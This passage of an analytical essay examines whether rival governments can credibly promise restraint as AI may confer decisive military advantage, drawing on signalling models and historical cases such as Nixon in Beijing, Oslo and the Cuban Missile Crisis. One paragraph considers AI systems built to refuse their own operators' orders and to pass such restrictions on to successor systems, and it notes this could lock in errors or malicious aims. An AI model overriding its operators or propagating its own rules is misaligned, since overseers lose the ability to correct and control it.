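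Patell and Guest's **type-shift problem** arises even if the promise is sincere. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination becomes possible. In the model, B tolerates a chance of up to *c* divided by *V*<sub>B</sub> that a restrained A will turn aggressive. If B would lose 3 from war and 10 from subjugation, the limit is 30 per cent, the same threshold as in the belief example. In that example, A's offer reduced B's estimate of the chance that A was aggressive to 25 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive before its AI is ready, the total chance of facing an aggressive A rises to 32.5 per cent, so B attacks after all. B would hold back only if it put the chance of such a change below about 7 per cent, which would be demanding even over one presidential election.

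### Deposits and guarantees that remove the option

If reputation is too weak a penalty, the United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it attacked. The deposit is a reducible cost, because the United States would recover it by showing restraint. Again, it must be worth at least as much to the United States as domination. Patell and Guest see three difficulties: when to return the deposit, how large to make it, and how to stop an aggressive United States from taking it back by force.

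If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for the date to pass before attacking. One answer is to deposit AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American users could run the chips remotely for as long as they liked, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after an attack. The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and a sum large enough to matter may be politically impossible. To steal the chips from a host that was ready to destroy them immediately, an attacker would have to strike two targets at once.

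A more drastic option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. The United States might ensure that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities, or that they refused to help subjugate another country even when their operators told them to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Even a system that did refuse could contribute to ordinary research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that would not refuse. Engineers could try to make every system pass the restriction on to the next, but the same technique would make mistakes hard to correct and could just as easily lock in malicious aims.

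The guarantee could also apply to weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after it detects an attack. For this to reassure B, such weapons would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, and neither side could have a way to fool their sensors. A weapon that switched itself off when it crossed a border would be simpler, because it would need to detect only its own location, not who had started the war. Another scheme would disable American assets automatically if the United States struck first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

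Other proposed measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. The Pentagon could stop using the secrecy rules that prevent most members of Congress from learning about some weapons programmes, at least for weapons developed with AI. No single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

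Patell and Guest warn that changing the secrecy rules might alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way. A private assurance can have the same effect, because a government that promises "We will never use our new system against your submarines" reveals that it has a new system. A leader who wanted to keep her promise secret could also adopt few of the measures that would support it, since they involve legislators, companies or foreign hosts.

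### What diplomacy can still do

Private assurances are cheap talk by this reasoning, and Patell and Guest think they are weakest when the stakes are highest. They still see four uses for diplomacy, only one of which requires the recipient to treat the sender's statements as evidence of its intentions.

Private assurances can provide some information. A single statement means little, but if American officials stressed the same peaceful goals for years, China would be somewhat more likely to see American intentions as benign. Talks can also draw attention to shared interests. If American AI helped to eradicate a disease, China would benefit too, and would have more to lose from a war that stopped the work.

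Governments also use diplomatic meetings and contacts to negotiate and monitor costlier commitments, and to find out whether the other side believes their promises or is considering an attack. Regular meetings especially help with the type-shift problem, because each new government can repeat the promise and its rival can watch for a change. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States set up a direct hotline to Moscow, which CSET says benefited Washington by letting it send messages.

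Diplomacy has a better chance if the rival is unsure of the danger, which Patell and Guest think is the realistic case. The rival may doubt that the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage. Or it may expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case American restraint would have to last only until the rival caught up.

Delaney estimates in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a country which alone developed superintelligence would have a better than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because disabling another country's nuclear forces would be so hard. Suppose B is sure that A will develop superintelligence first and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A is aggressive. The danger to B is then 20 per cent if A's chance of gaining an advantage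 is 50 per cent, and 4 per cent if it is 10 per cent. Both figures are below the 30 per cent threshold, so B would wait even if A had promised nothing.

Delaney argues that doubt about a rival's AI capabilities probably makes war more likely, because two sides that cannot agree on their relative strength cannot find terms that both prefer to fighting. B may therefore be calmer if it doubts that AI can deliver domination, and more nervous if it thinks AI can but does not know how close A is to achieving it.

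### When costless words can inform

Some scholars think models like Fearon's underestimate ordinary diplomacy. Anne Sartori, in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), argues that governments protect a reputation for honesty because a rival that catches them bluffing will discount what they say next time, perhaps when they badly need to be believed. As a result, she argues, governments tell the truth often enough for others to learn from what they say. Fearon acknowledged that his result changes if states deal with each other repeatedly in similar enough situations.

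Sartori's argument could apply well to explanations after AI incidents. If A and B had many small incidents, and A's accounts kept matching the evidence on B's own machines, B would have grounds to believe A's account of a serious one. This works even in private, because B is the one who needs to remember A's record. The argument applies much less well to a promise not to exploit overwhelming power. That situation would arise once, B might discover a lie too late to respond, and A would no longer need B's trust. A patient aggressor could even be honest about small incidents to save its credibility for one large deception.

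In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager, who also worked on the Harack team's verification study, identified a different source of credibility. A private threat may lead its target to arm, look for allies or break off cooperation. A government that did not mean the threat would be reluctant to provoke that reaction, so the threat gives the target some evidence that the government means it.

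If B believes a simple promise of restraint, B relaxes, which is what an aggressive A wants. But some assurances contain a damaging admission. In the hospital case, A's minister said that the agent came from her country, which invited blame, demands for compensation and perhaps retaliation. A government that had ordered the attack and expected to escape detection would have been more likely to keep quiet. If B was about to trace the agent anyway, the admission added little to A's risk, and B should give it less weight.

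Other models in which statements alone are informative seem to need a public setting, which a private assurance lacks. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that leaders can reveal a sincere wish to cooperate just by announcing it, provided that businesses respond with changes to their plans that are expensive enough. Businesses cannot respond to a promise they have not heard. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, argue that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative, which also takes more than one private conversation.

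### Governments prefer to keep their hands free

The models suggest that a sincere government should tie its hands, and Fearon thought that leaders should generally prefer this to sinking costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that they avoid it. He found that governments in the main crises and alliances of the Cold War preferred to keep a way out, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. By his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 has been worded flexibly enough that a member could stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He also finds that states do not let computers start wars, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system, which many people think of as a doomsday machine, did not give computers that power.

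Reiter's claim covers only commitments to go to war, whereas a promise of restraint is a commitment to stay out of one. A government might start a war by breaking such a promise, but the promise itself would not oblige it to fight. Tying hands is therefore somewhat more attractive for AI assurances than for alliances. But a government may fear giving up a weapon that it later needs for its own defence, and schemes that automatically disable its data centres would leave a grave decision to a machine. Reiter expects governments to bind themselves only where they value credibility more than flexibility, and it is doubtful that they would do so with a technology whose military uses are still so uncertain.

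Reiter finds that governments would rather sink costs, since this leaves them free to choose later. This preference is a problem for AI assurances because Patell and Guest's model implies that sunk costs give a rival no evidence of restraint when the sender expects overwhelming power.

Reiter's findings also affect what a recipient should conclude when a sender refuses to bind itself. In the belief example, B's estimate that the sender was aggressive rose from 40 to 79 per cent when the sender made no offer, because restrained governments almost always made one. If governments of both types dislike giving up flexibility, restrained ones might make a binding commitment only 20 per cent of the time and aggressive ones 10 per cent. A commitment would still lower B's estimate to 25 per cent, but a refusal would raise it only to 43 per cent. A government that offers only a private promise may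 be keeping its options open for the same reasons other governments do, so B learns little from its refusal to offer more.

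## Theories in which secrecy makes a promise more believable

A recipient can still learn something from a private promise if making it puts the sender in danger. Yarhi-Milo uses this idea to explain why enemies have sometimes believed secret reassurances that required no sacrifice.

Suppose the prime minister of A wants to promise B, a rival, that A will never use AI to disable B's nuclear forces. A has a large opposition party that treats any concession to B as a betrayal. The prime minister sends an envoy with the promise and asks B to keep it secret. B's leader can now publish the promise and let her opponents punish her for it, and she cannot take this power back. Yarhi-Milo calls this danger "autonomous risk" because the leader who started the talks cannot control it. B's leader infers from the prime minister's willingness to take the risk that she probably means what she says.

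As in the signalling models, the words themselves are easy to say. They impress B's leader because A's leader takes a risk by saying them, and the size of that risk depends on politics in A. The theory therefore requires opposition at home, since a leader whom nobody would punish gives her enemy no leverage by confiding in him. B's leader also has to know that the opposition exists. Before Richard Nixon's visit to China, his adviser Henry Kissinger warned Premier Zhou Enlai that American conservatives were increasingly resisting the new policy and urged secrecy, according to an opinion piece in Taipei Times (2023). Zhou could have checked that warning against American newspapers.

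B's leader must also be able to make people in A believe the disclosure. If only the envoy and one official were in the room, the prime minister can deny everything. AI can now imitate voices well enough for her office to dismiss even a genuine recording as fake. Leaks are already unreliable. An event report from Tufts University on secret peace talks warns that too much secrecy can invite strategic leaks, "true or false", that throw negotiations off balance. B therefore has more leverage if the envoy left a signed paper, or if travel records show that the meeting took place.

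### When the risk deters the wrong government

B's inference is sound only if a leader who plans to break her word has less reason to take the risk than one who plans to keep it. This condition can easily fail. Suppose, for example, that being believed is worth 4 to a restrained A, which gains a calmer rival, and 10 to an aggressive A, which also gains the chance to exploit that rival later. The assurance is equally likely to become public whatever A does afterwards, and this risk lowers A's expected payoff by 6 in either case. A restrained A would lose 2 by giving the assurance, so it stays silent, while an aggressive A would gain 4 and gives it. B would then hear the promise only from governments that intended to break it.

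In a footnote to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) objects that the mechanism in Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* does not tie hands, because the risk of a hawkish public learning about secret talks does not depend on what the sender does next. He classes this risk as an installment cost, which for his purposes works like a sunk cost, and neither kind of cost gives a government a reason to keep its word.

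A loss of this sort can still separate sincere leaders from insincere ones if the sincere ones want the relationship more. If being believed were worth 10 to a restrained A and 4 to an aggressive one, the same expected loss of 6 would deter only the aggressive government from making the promise. This may describe a leader who badly wants to end an old conflict, as some of the Israeli officials behind the Oslo accord presumably did. It does not fit a race for overwhelming power well, since there Patell and Guest expect the aggressive government to gain more from being trusted.

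The theory is stronger if B is more likely to publish after a betrayal. Suppose the chance of exposure is 0.1 if A keeps the promise and 0.8 if A breaks it, and that exposure carries a penalty of 15. The expected penalty for betrayal is then 12, more than the 10 A would gain. If A is restrained, it faces an expected penalty of only 1.5 for a benefit worth 4, so it still gives the assurance. If A is aggressive, it might also give the assurance and keep it, provided it valued a calmer rival for its own sake. B could not tell which kind of government it was dealing with, but neither kind would have a reason to break the promise.

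In this version the penalty has to be above 12.5, or betrayal would still be worthwhile. It also has to be below 40, because a 10 per cent risk of a penalty that large would cancel out everything a restrained A hoped to gain. AI could make the two requirements incompatible, which is the power-shift problem again. If betrayal were worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 125 to deter it, but a restrained A would say nothing once the penalty passed 40.

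| Situation | Penalty | Restrained sender that keeps its promise | Aggressive sender that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure equally likely either way | Expected cost of 6 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Only the aggressive sender speaks |
| Exposure more likely after a betrayal | 15 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 10 − 12 = −2 | The restrained sender speaks and betrayal does not pay |
| The same, but AI makes betrayal worth 100 | 35 | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 | 100 − 28 = 72 | Both speak, and the aggressive sender cheats |
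| The same, with a larger penalty | 130 | 4 − 13 = −9 | 100 − 104 = −4 | Neither speaks |

In this example, exposure is eight times as likely after a betrayal as after a kept promise, so some penalty will work as long as betrayal is worth less than 32, which is eight times what a restrained A gains from being believed. If a more discreet channel cut the chance of exposing a kept promise from 0.1 to 0.02, a restrained A could tolerate a penalty of up to 200. A penalty of 150 would then deter even a betrayal worth 100. But it is hard to imagine what that penalty would be. The most a prime minister can usually lose is her office, her reputation and perhaps her liberty, while betrayal would win her country lasting dominance.

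B can also make betrayal less rewarding. Yoder describes a strategy in which the recipient keeps up limited containment however friendly the sender appears, so that a hostile sender gains less by pretending. B might spread its submarines more widely and keep some command systems off any network, whatever A promised. If this reduced the value of betrayal from 100 to 30, a penalty between 37.5 and 40 would work. But these precautions would also reduce what a restrained A gains from B's trust. If that gain fell from 4 to 3, a restrained A would stay silent once the penalty reached 30, and no penalty would work.

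A restrained A loses something even when everything goes well. In the example, it expects to lose 1.5 because of a promise it keeps. Yoder argues that reassurance generally differs from threats in this way. A government that means its public threat never suffers the penalty for backing down, so it can make the threat as binding as it likes. Most of the reassuring steps that scholars have proposed, such as cutting forces or accepting arms control, leave even an honest government more exposed to its enemies. Honest governments therefore make only modest gestures, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

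### Whether the recipient would publish

The improved example depends on B being far more likely to expose a broken promise than a kept one. B has good reasons to keep the promise secret while A is honoring it. Publishing it would end the conversation, and might bring down the prime minister and replace her with someone from the party that hates B.

Rivals have kept each other's secrets even while their forces were fighting. In late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was secretly fighting an air war against United Nations forces over North Korea. The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with pilots flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*). Washington did not publicise this. Winter-Levy was reviewing *Secret Wars*, in which the political scientist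 Austin Carson argues that great powers often stay silent about each other's covert interventions to keep a war limited. The Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars Covert Conflict in International Politics* explains that a government that publicises its rival's role may stir up hawkish opinion and then find it harder to avoid escalation.

Carson told E-International Relations that adversaries should often resist exposing one another to score points. He also acknowledged that this restraint creates a moral hazard, because a government confident that it won't be exposed may be more willing to intervene. Assurances have a similar problem. If A's prime minister is sure that B will never publish what she says, she takes no risk by confiding in B, so her doing so gives B no extra reason to believe her.

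If A broke its promise, B would have less reason to keep the promise secret, since a channel that A has used to lie is less useful. But B might still need that channel the next time an AI agent gets into its hospitals. If B's leader published the promise, he might also have to explain to his own public why he trusted A, or what he promised in return. Other governments might then stop confiding in him.

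B also cannot expose a betrayal it has not noticed, and many violations of an AI promise would be hard to detect. Suppose that, for all these reasons, the chance of exposure after a betrayal is 0.2 rather than the example's 0.8. The penalty would then have to exceed 50 to deter a betrayal worth only 10, but a restrained A would still stay silent if the penalty were above 40, so no penalty works even when AI offers no large gain.

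B might also misuse its leverage while A was keeping the promise. B's leader could demand trade concessions in return for his silence, or publish shortly before an election because he preferred the other candidate. A restrained government that expects this will estimate the risk at well above 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would fall silent once the penalty passed about 13, which leaves almost no range of penalties high enough to deter betrayal but low enough to allow honest speech.

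### What the public at home would punish

The example also assumes that exposure hurts the prime minister as much after she breaks the promise as before. Yoder, like Patell and Guest, doubts that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary. Hawkish voters are more likely to object to her making the concession at all.

A leader caught after a betrayal could even present the promise as a trick that worked. If the penalty for being found out were 15 when she had kept the promise but only 5 when she had broken it, the expected penalty for betrayal would fall from 12 to 4. An aggressive A would then gain 6 by making the promise and breaking it, while a restrained A would still gain 2.5 by keeping it. Both would give the same assurance, so B could not use it to tell them apart. B would be even worse off if it believed the prime minister because of the risk she had apparently taken.

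Some voters may care more about the secrecy than about the policy. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* argues that when a covert intervention is exposed, voters in a democracy may feel that their leader bypassed checks and balances, even if they would have supported the intervention. A secret promise about AI could draw the same complaint, particularly if it limited what the armed forces could build and the legislature had never heard of it. These voters would object whether or not the prime minister kept her word, so exposure would hurt her equally in both cases, as the improved example assumes. The penalty could still deter betrayal if B were much more likely to publish after a betrayal.

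Allies could be better placed to punish a broken promise. Yoder suggests that if a state breaks a promise to cooperate with another state, its allies might worry that it will treat them the same way. This works only if the state needs its allies, they could realistically leave, and they dislike what it has done. Japan might doubt an American government that broke its word to a friendly country, but it might be relieved if Washington broke a secret promise to China.

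The penalty also falls mainly on the leader who made the promise. Yoder quotes Fearon's observation that commitments lasting many years do not attach to a particular leader as firmly as those made in a crisis. If A's prime minister promises in 2026 not to exploit a system that engineers will finish in 2031, a successor may be in office by then. He could break the promise with little to fear from its exposure, and might publish it to discredit her. The theory therefore suits promises that the same leader will have to keep soon, such as a promise to shut down a runaway agent within a day.

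### Leaders without an open opposition

Yarhi-Milo's cases involve leaders who had to worry about legislators, voters and coalition partners. If A were a one-party state, its leader would have no opposition party for B to inform. He might still fear generals who want the weapons he is promising not to build, or colleagues waiting for him to make a mistake. But B would have trouble judging how serious that danger was. The leader could say that his generals would be furious if they knew, but he could make that claim, like the promise itself, even if it were false.

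The theory therefore implies that an American president's secret assurances are likely to be more persuasive in Beijing than a Chinese leader's are in Washington. Chinese officials can read congressional speeches and opinion polls to estimate what the president risks by reassuring them. American officials have much less information about what a Chinese leader risks, so they may have to rely on other evidence, such as inspections or a concession that is hard to reverse.

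A strong opposition means A's prime minister risks more by making the promise, because she is more likely to lose office if it comes out, but it also makes her less likely to stay in office long enough to keep it. B might believe that she is completely sincere and still prepare for a successor who does not intend to keep the promise.

### Covert signals and private threats

Scholars have also studied how governments communicate in secret when they want to look determined. Their findings are helpful here but need to be applied carefully, because convincing a rival that one will fight is different from convincing it that one will hold back.

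In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) used recently declassified records to study Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan during the Cold War. They found that adversaries and local partners noticed the secret military aid and inferred from it how committed the sender was. They propose that the aid was credible because the sender had spent resources it could not recover, risked escalation by the other side, and taken a political risk at home.

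Only the domestic risk applies easily to an AI assurance, and it is the same mechanism as in Yarhi-Milo's earlier theory. B would learn little from A's secret spending if an aggressive A would gladly spend more. The equivalent of risking escalation would be for A to accept a military weakness that only B knew about. A could do this by letting B's engineers see how it defends its data centres, for example, but an honest government may well refuse.

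O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the study persuasive overall but asked why covert action should not count as a sign of weakness. It usually costs less than open intervention and carries less risk of escalation, and a leader who hides an operation because it is unpopular may abandon it once it becomes public. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, said that covert actions were designed "so that these things did not explode in the President's face". A secret promise raises the same doubt. B's leader might admire the prime minister's courage in approaching him, or he might conclude that she would disown the promise if it became public.

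According to O'Rourke, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that observers take a leader's constraints into account. If open intervention is politically impossible, observers compare covert action with doing nothing, so they see it as a serious commitment. By the same reasoning, B should ask whether A's prime minister could have made her promise in public. If her parliament would have blocked a public promise, a private one was the most she could offer. If she could easily have announced it and chose not to, B has reason to suspect that she wants to be able to deny it.

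O'Rourke replies that it is often unclear whether a leader was constrained. She counts 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones. In most of the covert cases, she argues, Washington did not intervene openly because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops, not because it feared serious consequences. Governments also have so many other reasons for secrecy that the target may not recognise a covert action as a message. AI assurances can be misread in the same way. A minister may keep a call private only because it describes a security flaw, and B would be wrong to treat that secrecy as proof that she was risking her career.

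In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) instead models how secrecy can help without making a statement more credible. Both leaders in the model have a domestic audience. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but it can be just as effective because the leader who receives it can give way without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada.

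The same protection could help the recipient of an assurance. In the hospital case, B's minister may think A's explanation is probably true. If A gives it publicly, the minister has to justify his patience to voters who have just seen ambulances turned away, and some of them will want retaliation. If A gives it privately, he can accept it and let the investigation continue. In the earlier belief example, B held back as long as it put the chance that A was aggressive below 30 per cent. Suppose public anger lowered that limit to 20 per cent. If B put the chance at 25 per cent, it would hold back after a private call but retaliate after a public one, although it believed A equally in both cases.

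This extends Kurizaki's argument about threats to assurances, and it assumes that the incident stays out of the news or that nobody yet suspects A. Still, it suggests that a private assurance can prevent a conflict even when B remains quite doubtful. The assurance helps most when B already nearly believes A and mainly needs a politically safe way to wait.

### What it costs to hide a hostile policy

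B can also learn from an absence of hostile signs. Yoder and Spaniel start from the fact that the people who plan and carry out a hostile policy have to communicate, and outsiders may notice. A government that wants to appear friendly while it prepares to exploit its rival must monitor its own staff and restrict what they tell each other, which can make the policy considerably worse. If secrets are hard to keep in A, a long period without hostile signs is therefore some evidence that A has no hostile plan.

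Suppose again, for illustration, that 600 out of 1,000 governments are restrained and 400 are aggressive. In countries where secrets are hard to keep, half of the aggressive governments reveal themselves within a year. Another 5 per cent of the restrained ones wrongly appear aggressive, perhaps because a general says something careless. After a quiet year, 570 restrained governments and 200 aggressive ones would remain, so B's estimate of the chance that A is aggressive would fall from 40 to 26 per cent. In countries where only one aggressive government in ten reveals itself, 360 aggressive governments would remain alongside the same 570 restrained ones, and the chance would fall only to 39 per cent.

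An aggressive government in an open country could try to be as secretive as one in a closed country. It might split its AI engineers into small groups that did not know what the others were doing. The groups would probably repeat each other's mistakes, and the officers planning to use the system might have a poor idea of what it could do. If secrecy delayed the project by two years, the government might lose the lead that made the plan attractive. Some aggressive governments would decide that pretending to be friendly was not worth the trouble, so apparent friendliness would be better evidence of restraint.

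Researchers who change employers, give talks and argue online should strengthen this effect, because they are difficult to include in a secret plan and expensive to replace. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the dangers of racing to build artificial superintelligence, lists whistleblowing, outside auditors and controls on chips among the methods that together could form a robust verification system. It also argues that the checks need not be close to perfect, because a race would be so dangerous that both sides have a great deal to gain from cooperating. That is reasonable if both governments expect a race to end badly for everyone. If one of them thinks it can win safely, it has more to gain from cheating, and B needs better evidence.

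Whistleblowers are less helpful if they know what a system can do but not what the government intends to do with it. An engineer might reveal that a model is very good at finding submarines without knowing whether A plans to track B's fleet or protect its own.

B could also misread what it hears. A restrained government may employ scientists who loudly demand victory over B, and B may mistake their remarks for official policy. A hostile government can explain away a suspicious act. Yoder recalls that Nazi Germany told the Allies it wanted to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its aggression seem limited. A government that B caught building an enormous data centre could say it was for medical research, and this might be true for several years.

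Openness can make an honest private assurance riskier too. Suppose A's prime minister secretly promises B that a particular laboratory will not work on missile defence. She has to tell the laboratory's managers something, and the people who would reveal a violation might just as easily reveal the promise. If that makes a kept promise more likely to be exposed, a smaller penalty for exposure would be enough to stop a restrained government from making the promise. The prime minister may avoid this by promising something that only she and a few officials have to carry out, but then few people would be able to reveal that she had broken it.

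Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their model with German reassurances in July 1914, when a deception had to last only weeks. A secret programme to build a dangerous AI system might have to stay hidden for years, with many more chances for someone to talk. A period without leaks can therefore reassure B more if A has promised not to build such a system than if A already has one and has promised not to use it. A leader and a few officers might break the second promise in an afternoon.

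## Archival cases: secret promises kept and broken

Private assurances can stay secret for decades, but once governments declassify the records, historians can compare what a leader promised with how the recipient reacted and what the leader's government did next. The best-documented promises between adversaries concern things the recipient would eventually see, such as the withdrawal of troops from an island or the removal of missiles from their launch sites. Assurances about hidden weapons research are more like assurances about AI, and the Soviet Union and Pakistan both gave false assurances about such research.

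### Nixon's promises on Taiwan, 1972

On 22 February 1972, the first day of his talks in Beijing, Richard Nixon told Premier Zhou Enlai, "There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China." He also promised that American officials would stop calling Taiwan's status undetermined, "if I can control our bureaucracy", according to the transcript quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times says he told Zhou that he would withdraw American forces from the island in his second term. In the communiqué that the two governments published five days later, the United States only acknowledged the Chinese view that Taiwan was part of China and set no date for withdrawing its forces.

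Nixon faced an election in November 1972, and Taiwan had powerful supporters in his party. In October 1971 he told Kissinger that if they could not find vague enough wording for the communiqué, they would have to handle the matter privately. The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) notes that in Beijing he insisted he could not make a "secret deal", yet nearly pledged to settle the Taiwan issue after the election if Zhou would be patient.

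The White House limited the talks to a few people. Its *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972) lists only Nixon, Kissinger and two of Kissinger's staff on the American side. Secretary of State William Rogers was also in Beijing, but he met the Chinese foreign minister separately. The State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* records them discussing Vietnam and Cambodia on 24 February. On a trip the previous October, Kissinger had refused to use State Department translators because he feared leaks. As the National Security Archive points out, the American record of those October talks therefore relies on Chinese interpretation.

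Zhou could check some of Nixon's promises. He would notice if an American official again called Taiwan's status undetermined, and Chinese intelligence could estimate how many U.S. troops were on the island. He could not check what Nixon would do after the election, but he accepted the vaguer communiqué and told Nixon that someone with "profound understanding" would see the common ground in it. The State Department's summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing, February 25, 1972* records Kissinger thanking Zhou for wording that would help Nixon mollify his critics at home.

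Yarhi-Milo uses this case to test her theory that a leader's weakness at home can make his secret promises believable. Zhou clearly understood Nixon's weakness, but he used that knowledge to protect Nixon in the communiqué. He also had a reason unrelated to secrecy to take a chance on Nixon. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Beijing wanted a counterweight to Moscow. Beijing badly needed the visit to succeed, so a vague promise on Taiwan may have been enough.

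Nixon kept only part of the promise himself. Troop numbers on Taiwan fell while he was president, but he resigned in August 1974 without recognising the government in Beijing. Jimmy Carter recognised it in January 1979, and the last American troops left Taiwan the same year. China had waited seven years for an outcome that depended on a president who had promised Zhou nothing. The opinion piece in Taipei Times objects to secret assurances partly for this reason. It argues that American diplomacy cannot bind future presidents if one president tells a foreign leader one thing and his successors the opposite.

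Nixon gave another private assurance three months later, in Leonid Brezhnev's office in the Kremlin. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023) quotes Nixon promising to take no steps against Soviet interests, "privately or publicly", and asking Brezhnev to rely on the private channel over anything others told him. Yet during the visit to Beijing, Kissinger had briefed a Chinese marshal on the Soviet forces near China's border. A leader who talks privately to two rivals can give them contradictory assurances, and neither will find out unless the rivals tell each other what they heard.

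### The Oslo talks, 1993

Secret talks in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) began in January 1993. Israel offered Palestinians self-rule in most of the Gaza Strip and the town of Jericho. It later agreed to recognise the PLO, which in turn recognised Israel and renounced terrorism. Many Israelis regarded the PLO as a terrorist group, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin had only a narrow majority in parliament. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, had rivals who would call any compromise a surrender.

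At first the Israeli negotiators were two academics with no official position, so the PLO could not tell whether they spoke for Rabin, and it pressed for someone who did. In May the government sent the head of its foreign ministry, Uri Savir, and soon afterwards a lawyer, Joel Singer. In *Sealing the Deal* (The American Interest, 2018), Singer recalls that he negotiated for Rabin and Foreign Minister Shimon Peres as a volunteer while keeping his job at a Washington law firm. Rabin could easily have disowned the academics, and perhaps even Singer, but disowning Savir would have been much harder. Sending Savir therefore gave the PLO better evidence that the offer was serious, and more to expose if it was not, which is close to what Yarhi-Milo's theory predicts.

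Rabin's public conduct during these months gave the PLO little encouragement. His government deported more than 400 Palestinian Islamic radicals to Lebanon in December 1992 and closed the West Bank and Gaza in March 1993. Makovsky studies both decisions in *Making Peace with the PLO*, which draws on scores of interviews with officials from Israel, the PLO and other governments. A PLO official could have concluded either that the talks were a trick or that Rabin needed to look tough so that he could sell a compromise later. Rabin's public acts fitted both explanations, so what happened in the private channel mattered more.

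The secrecy lasted about eight months. On 13 September 1993, Peres and the PLO official Mahmoud Abbas signed the agreement on the White House lawn, where Rabin and Arafat shook hands. From then on the PLO had a public text to hold Israel to. Israeli forces left most of Gaza and Jericho in May 1994. Secrecy had helped the two sides reach an agreement despite its opponents, but it could not protect the agreement from them afterwards. An Israeli extremist murdered Rabin in November 1995, and the two sides never reached the permanent settlement they had planned to complete by 1999.

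### The missiles in Turkey, 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States had nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. On 26 October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote privately to President John F. Kennedy, suggesting that Soviet missiles in Cuba would be unnecessary if the United States pledged not to invade. The next day he publicly demanded that the Jupiters leave Turkey as well. Framel quotes Kennedy asking his advisers, in a discussion his office secretly recorded, "Why wouldn't they say it in private if they were serious?" Kennedy assumed that a rival who wanted a deal would offer it privately, which is almost the opposite of the theory that leaders discount private statements.

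Kennedy replied to the private letter and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy said that if the missiles in Turkey were the only obstacle, the president did not see an "insurmountable difficulty". He asked for secrecy because the missiles were part of a NATO commitment, and the allies, Turkey above all, would have objected if Washington had traded away their protection to save itself. Khrushchev announced publicly that he would remove the missiles from Cuba. Through Dobrynin he also sent word that the Kremlin expected the White House to keep its promise on Turkey, and that he would not mention it in public.

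Early in the crisis, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had advised the president to write to Khrushchev so that Khrushchev would have to answer in writing, which would prevent a "fuzzy conversation". But the Kennedys did not want their promise about Turkey in writing. On 30 October Robert Kennedy returned to Dobrynin a confidential letter in which Khrushchev had set out the understanding. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that day, Kennedy confirmed the promise but refused to exchange letters about it, because a letter might surface years later and ruin his political career.

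Robert Kennedy's refusal of the letter partly supports the theory of secret reassurance and partly undermines it. He told Dobrynin how badly exposure would hurt him, which suggested that the promise was a real political risk. But returning the letter also removed the best proof that Khrushchev could have published, leaving Moscow with its ambassador's reports, which the White House could have denied.

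Khrushchev did not have to rely on the threat of exposure, however, because Soviet intelligence could check whether the Jupiters had been removed. The missiles were large and stood above ground at sites the Soviet military knew about, and Robert Kennedy had said that removing them would take four or five months. American crews took down the last of them in April 1963, roughly on schedule.

It was also an easy promise to keep. Framel notes that the president had favoured a trade early in the crisis, and that the missiles were ageing and had caused him a good deal of trouble. He gave up little military strength, and breaking his word might have restarted the crisis. The case is therefore only weak evidence that a government would keep a promise to forgo an AI system that would give it a large advantage.

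It is also unclear how much the promise contributed to ending the crisis. Historians disagree about whether Khrushchev decided to accept Kennedy's terms before or after he heard what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin. If he decided before, the assurance on Turkey made his retreat easier to accept but did not cause it.

Framel concludes, in a master's thesis on this crisis alone, that the private messages mattered because they were clearer than public statements and military moves. Khrushchev learned that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and that hospitals were preparing for mass casualties, and he suspected that Kennedy's generals were gaining control. Kennedy's advisers had a similar suspicion about Khrushchev, who was in fact firmly in charge. The two leaders' messages to each other, by contrast, were quite direct. Clarity is a separate advantage from credibility, because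 knowing what the sender is promising is useful even if the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Soviet denials about biological weapons, 1990–1992

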